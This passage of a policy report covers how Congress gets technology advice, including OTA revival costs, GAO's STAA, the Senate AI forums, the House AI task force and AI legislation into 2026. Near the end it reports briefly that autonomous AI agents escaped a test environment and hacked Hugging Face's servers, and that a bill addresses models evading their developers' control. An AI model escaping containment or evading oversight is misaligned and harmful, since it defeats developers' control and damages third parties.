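| Proposal | Cost per year | People at GAO's average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Last request to revive OTA | $6 million | 21 |
| STAA under the Tech FUTURES draft | $13.4 million | 47 |
| OTA's last full-year budget in today's money | about $45 million | about 160 |
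| Graves's estimate | nearly $100 million | about 350 |

The calculation is rough, but it gives about the right answer for OTA, which had a legal cap of 143 employees. By the same calculation, the $13.4 million in the Tech FUTURES draft would pay for less than half of STAA's staff if the team still has more than 100 people. The commission should make clear whether the money would add to what GAO already spends on the team, which makes sense, or be the team's whole budget, which would be a severe cut.

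The Tech CONNECT draft does not specify a funding amount, but its design would probably be the cheapest of the three because it leaves most of the research to GAO and CRS.

A $6 million office would struggle with a two-week limit. If each of the 535 voting members sent it one question a year, each of its 21 employees would have about 25 to answer, or one every two weeks. They would have no time for long assessments, the main reason to have the office. Scientists whose universities or companies kept paying them would cost Congress less, but the office would then have the fellowships' problem with outside money. Six million dollars could not pay for a new OTA, but it could pay for a trial with a narrow set of subjects.

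### Would members use it?

In an October 2026 essay for the Federation of American Scientists, Erica Goldman argued that OTA closed because too few members ever used it. She draws on research by David Cash, William Clark and colleagues, which found that advice influences decisions when it is credible, comes from a process that people accept as fair, and is relevant to the decision at hand. Trying to improve one of these qualities usually damages another. Goldman thinks OTA's advice was credible and its process was accepted as fair, but that its work was never relevant to the decisions members had to make.

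The history of the other agencies gives her argument some support. GAO and CRS had users throughout Congress, and both survived the cuts of the 1990s. GAO survived again in 2025. It now works for the chairs or senior minority members of more than 90% of standing committees, who have reason to object to proposals to halve its budget.

Goldman is probably right that OTA had too few supporters, but it took the 1994 election to close the office. Low demand does not explain the timing, because ordinary members could not request assessments in 1985 either, and Congress kept funding OTA for another decade. The 1972 law was also part of the problem, because members who had no right to order a study had less reason to defend the office.

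On paper, a separate office with rules like those in the 2023 bill is the best answer. Any member could ask for help, and the board would have to hold an annual meeting where members could suggest subjects. Quick answers would give members a reason to come back, but they would also be the office's least carefully reviewed work, since the 2023 bill let staff provide them without the board. A two-page memo could therefore cause a new office the same trouble that Carter's missile-defense paper caused OTA.

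GAO has the better starting position. Brown reports that it provided technical assistance more than 640 times in fiscal 2025, from briefings to comments on bills, although 218 of those instances concerned appropriations law and the total covers far more than science. GAO's weakness is access for ordinary members, because legal mandates take priority and typically account for about half of its ongoing work. The Tech FUTURES requirement to tell every member what STAA can do for them would be an easy way to find new users, if STAA had enough staff to help them.

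The advisory office might also create demand by putting experts on the committees that write bills. It would help least with long studies that neither GAO nor CRS has time to do.

If Congress has only a few million dollars to spend, it would do better to spend it on STAA, which already has staff and people who use its work. A separate office becomes the better choice with a budget of about the size OTA had, but that is more than seven times what supporters of a separate office last requested.

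### Duplication and bias

Opponents of revival have a stronger argument about duplication now than in 1995, because STAA does much of the work OTA used to do. The sponsors of H.R. 10946 cited artificial intelligence, fusion energy and biotechnology as reasons for a new office, and GAO's list of assessments covers all three. The 2023 bill required the new office to coordinate with GAO and CRS but included no rule for deciding which would proceed when two of them wanted to study the same subject. Sponsors could answer much of this objection by giving the new office the long, early studies and leaving the evaluation of federal programs to GAO.

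The charge of bias is harder to answer with a rule. An evenly split board can keep one party from controlling the agenda, and giving each party an equal number of assessments can keep one from using up the staff's time. Neither rule balances the staff's own political views, which were part of Newt Gingrich's complaint about OTA. Scientists on leave from a company or a university might also have a stake in an assessment's conclusions. An error by a central office can mislead both parties, while a fellow's error usually affects one office.

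Publication and outside review are better protection than balancing the staff's politics, but the 2023 bill's publication rule did not cover briefings or informal advice. If two-week answers become most of what a new office does, Congress will need to decide whether to publish those too. Publishing them might lead members to ask fewer frank questions, but it would let the other party check what the office had said.

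## What the Senate AI forums and the House task force show

When AI became an urgent subject in 2023, Congress had 38 AAAS fellows and GAO's technology team, but no separate assessment office. Leaders in each chamber made their own arrangements to learn about AI. Four senators held a series of meetings with outside experts, and the House then set up a task force of its own members.

### The AI Insight Forums

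*US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) identifies the four senators as Democrats Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, and Martin Heinrich, and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. They began with three briefings for senators in summer 2023, one of them classified, and held nine closed-door AI Insight Forums that autumn. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* (2024) lists everyone who took part. The counts in the last column below are based on the job titles in that list and include investment firms.

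| Date in 2023 | Subject | Guests | From businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 13 | Inaugural forum | 31 | 15 |
| October 24 | Supporting US innovation | 21 | 8 |
| November 1 | The workforce | 15 | 4 |
| November 1 | High-impact uses, such as lending and health care | 16 | 8 |
| November 8 | Elections and democracy | 18 | 5 |
| November 8 | Privacy and liability | 16 | 3 |
| November 29 | Transparency and copyright | 19 | 8 |
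| December 6 | Safeguarding against AI risks | 17 | 7 |
| December 6 | National security | 21 | 9 |

Businesses filled 67 of the 174 places at the nine Senate forums, or 39%. About 20 guests came from universities and 16 from unions, and most of the rest came from think tanks, civil rights groups and trade associations. The first forum attracted the most attention and had the most executives, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman. Only one of its 31 guests, Deborah Raji of Berkeley, was there as a university researcher. Nobody on the nine guest lists came from GAO, CRS or the National Academies.

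Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, objected to colleagues hearing from technology executives in private. The organizers argued that AI does not fit under any one committee, and that experts who rarely meet would challenge each other more candidly in a closed room. They invited every senator, moderated the forums themselves, and linked to the guests' written statements in the roadmap.

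The complaint about industry is fair for the first forum but weaker for the series as a whole. The secrecy did more damage, because outsiders can read what the guests prepared but not how they answered one another, which was the reason for having the meetings. The summary of the eighth forum notes that participants "varied substantially" in how much they worried about catastrophe, but not who thought what or why. OTA's missile-defense report set out each side's reasoning, so a member who missed the meetings could still follow the argument.

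### What the roadmap asked for

The senators' roadmap, published in May 2024, was a list of requests to committees and agencies. Richards (2024), of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, counted more than 80. The largest was for at least $32 billion a year in spending on AI innovation outside defense, a figure from an earlier national commission. Everyone at the second forum had agreed on spending at least that much, though many worked for companies or universities that might receive some of the money.

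The roadmap was much less definite about regulation. *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found few calls for explicit guardrails. The senators supported a strong federal privacy law, but they mostly asked committees to consider whether a rule was necessary.

Some of these requests were, in effect, for technology assessments. The senators wanted committees to define artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most things people can, and to estimate how likely and how dangerous it was. They also wanted a framework for deciding when the government should require testing before a model's release. Committee staff would have struggled to do that work alongside their other duties. The roadmap proposed ways to recruit AI specialists for federal agencies and the military, but none for Congress.

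### The House task force

Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, launched the House AI task force in February 2024 with 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats from 20 committees. Its chair, Jay Obernolte, is the only member of Congress with a graduate degree in AI, according to The Ripon Society's *Obernolte, Bera Discuss Future of AI, Bipartisan Task Force* (2025). The Democratic co-chair, Ted Lieu, is one of three members with a computer science degree, according to TIME. The task force therefore shows how well Congress can inform itself under favorable conditions, because few other technologies have two members so well prepared to lead a study.

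The task force met 25 times and spoke with more than 100 experts, officials and business leaders. Its 253-page report of December 17, 2024, contained 66 key findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters, according to *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024). Obernolte seems to have used the meetings to teach as well as to write the report. Darrell Issa, a Republican on the task force, told Bloomberg Government that Obernolte did not "push his conclusions" but encouraged colleagues to learn for themselves (*AI Leader Obernolte to Steer Policy Push in Incoming Congress*).

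In *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (Office of Hakeem Jeffries, 2024), Lieu said AI was changing so fast that "we don't know what we don't know" and called the task force's report only a first step. He also praised the "tremendous staff work" behind it.

Fellows probably did some of that work. The report names Dean Alderucci and Connie Hsueh among its lead staff. A 2025 travel filing with the Clerk of the House lists Alderucci as a Congressional Innovation Fellow, TechCongress's title for its fellows, on the House Science Committee. The American Institute of Physics page *Congressional Fellows* includes a Connie Hsueh with a Stanford doctorate in applied physics, very likely the same person. But the filing is from after the report came out, and there is no record of which findings either of them worked on, or of any contribution by AAAS's AI cohort.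 The report is therefore not evidence for or against the cohort's usefulness.

The task force did not continue into the next Congress as a standing body. In February 2025, Obernolte was pushing for a select committee on AI, according to Axios' *What we're hearing* (2025). By April 2026, Lieu's office was calling the two men the task force's former heads. The House Democrats' Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, set up in December 2025, is a separate, one-party group.

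### What became of the recommendations

The clearest success was the Take It Down Act, which in May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including ones made with AI, and required websites to remove them when victims ask. The roadmap had asked committees to consider legislation on such images, and DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024) noted that task force members had singled out the problem for quick action. The harm was easy to understand and both parties wanted to stop it, so the law is weak evidence of how Congress handles harder technical questions.

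Most of the rest moved slowly. Lieu and Obernolte introduced the American Leadership in AI Act in April 2026, 16 months after the task force's report. It combined more than 20 bipartisan proposals based on many of the task force's recommendations, according to the Office of Ted Lieu (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a broader discussion draft from June by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would regulate frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose systems, and put a federal center for AI standards and testing into law. Licensed private auditors would check whether developers managed the risks adequately. Another section covers the "federalization" of state laws on developing AI models. The draft also covers a national research resource that the senators had wanted Congress to authorize two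 years earlier, which suggests that Congress had still not done so.

In July, autonomous agents built by OpenAI escaped from a test environment and hacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act the same month. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to disclose risks, submit to independent safety reviews and report dangerous incidents.

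Ten House members, seven Democrats and three Republicans, then wrote to House leaders on September 16 asking for urgent action. They included both former heads of the task force. According to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), they pointed to "dozens of bipartisan bills" that committees had already approved and sent to the full House.

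Two months later, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Its chairs are George Whitesides and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who was hiring an AI aide. Wheatley (2026), in *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*, reports that they plan to propose and endorse bills and to arrange expert briefings after serious incidents. A caucus is a voluntary group and cannot send a bill to the House floor.

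### Knowledge or political will

The September letter is strong evidence that Congress lacks will more than knowledge. Its signers wanted House leaders to take up bills that committees had already studied and approved. More experts would not have helped much, since the leaders decide what reaches the floor. Whitesides made a similar point about the caucus, saying that most other House groups concentrate on educating members or writing legislation within one party.

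Members introduced more than 100 AI bills in the 2023-24 Congress, and most of them failed, according to The Hill. The White House has strongly opposed heavy regulation of AI, which gives Republican leaders a reason to wait regardless of how well they understand the technology. Even expertise inside the party may have little influence. Some people who follow AI policy were surprised that Obernolte was missing from a later Republican push for federal standards, though his spokesman said he remained fully engaged with his leaders and the administration.

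People who think the shortage is of knowledge can cite the questions the senators passed to committees in 2024. The June 2026 draft shows why they matter. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The senators had preferred rules based on what a system can do, with substitute measures where tests were not good enough. Computing power is one such substitute and is easy to check. But as training methods improve, a model below the threshold may match older models above it in capability, and someone has to notice when that happens and tell Congress.

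The draft's safety standard is harder still. A developer's precautions would be acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. "Catastrophic" means a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through means such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that no human supervises. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate most of those probabilities. Private auditors and a center in the Commerce Department would do much of the judging, so Congress would depend on the executive branch for technical advice, as it did in the 1960s.

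Lack of will better explains why Congress has passed so little, because many bills were ready for a vote. Lack of knowledge matters more to the quality of the bills. The two problems also reinforce each other, since a leader who doesn't want to act can always call for more study. An independent assessment would make that excuse harder to use, but it could not force a vote.

### Companies, universities and independent advice

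Companies have many ways to reach Congress besides the forums. OpenAI disclosed $1.76 million in federal lobbying spending for 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. The 2024 sum would have paid 16 Horizon fellows the $105,000 salary that most of them earned, and OpenAI spent little compared with the largest technology companies.

Agreement between lobbyists and lawmakers is easy to find. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024), welcomed the House report as closely matching its own call for rules that vary by industry and risk. The match may show the Chamber's influence, but members who prefer to work through existing regulators could have reached the same view on their own. AI safety groups and industry both support the FRONTIER Act, so business support alone does not show that companies wrote a bill.

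In the filings that involve AI training, sponsored trips look less like lobbying than the phrase suggests. In August 2025 Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI held a boot camp for congressional staff. A filing with the Clerk of the House (2025) lists about $1,700 in travel, lodging and meals for one participant, Alan McQuinn. McQuinn was another of the lead staff on the task force's report, but the trip came eight months after its publication. Other guests worked for the House Intelligence and Science committees and for Jeffries. A second filing with the Clerk of the House (2026) includes MIT's invitation to a Science Committee aide to attend an AI seminar for senior congressional staff.

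University courses can teach staff much that a company briefing would leave out. But universities want federal research money and access to computing power, and these aides work on bills that cover both. The sponsors also choose the guests. For the 2025 trip to which Alderucci was invited, the sponsor picked staff from science and technology committees and from the offices of members interested in innovation. Aides who handle AI as a small part of agriculture or housing policy probably need the help more and are less likely to be invited.

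Congressional staff had access to independent advice during these years and used it. Staff from 14 committees and 50 members' offices attended a series of expert presentations that GAO held in a House office building. GAO's 15-person Innovation Lab helps with reports on AI and has produced a framework for holding federal agencies accountable for how they use AI.

Outside interests have had an advantage over GAO in time and access, because a company can send someone whenever a member is free, while GAO has to fit members' questions around the studies Congress requires. Congress also had no "house inspector", in Blair's phrase, to compare what OpenAI, Stanford and a union had told different offices.

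### Keeping up with AI

The one-off panels worked quickly. The senators published their roadmap eight months after the first forum, and the task force finished in ten months. An OTA study that started on the day of the first forum would probably not have appeared until March 2025, after both reports. This is a serious concern for advocates of a permanent body, because a single 18-month assessment of AI could easily be out of date when it came out.

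The Senate roadmap, published in May 2024, does not mention AI agents, the systems that carry out long tasks on their own. By the summer of 2026, agents were the main reason for alarm in the House. The omission was understandable when the senators wrote the roadmap, but their forums had ended, and no staff had the job of revising it as the technology changed.

Individual members kept up much better. The discussion draft from Obernolte and Trahan, dated June 2, 2026, already covered unsupervised cyberattacks by AI and models that evade their developers' control. The Hugging Face hack came the following month. By then Obernolte had worked on the subject through the task force, the April bill and the draft, so the continuity came from him and a few colleagues. Congress would lose much of it if they retired or lost their seats.

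One-year staff bring recent knowledge, which is valuable in a fast-moving field. TechCongress' *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* (2026) lists Alexander Koch, who built news-analysis tools with language models before joining the House Foreign Affairs Committee's majority staff, and Daniel Reichert, a former cryptography architect at LinkedIn who went to Senator Ron Wyden's office. Few permanent aides could have the same hands-on experience with current systems.

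Fellows can leave at bad times, though. According to Wood, Guenevere Chen worked in Congress from September 2, 2025, to August 31, 2026. She was there for the June draft and the July hack, but her year ended about two weeks before the letter to House leaders. Any new fellow would still have been settling in at the time of the letter.

Obernolte has since sponsored H.R. 10946, the bill for a permanent technology office. His support is significant because he knows more about AI than almost anyone else in Congress and has seen what a temporary panel can do.
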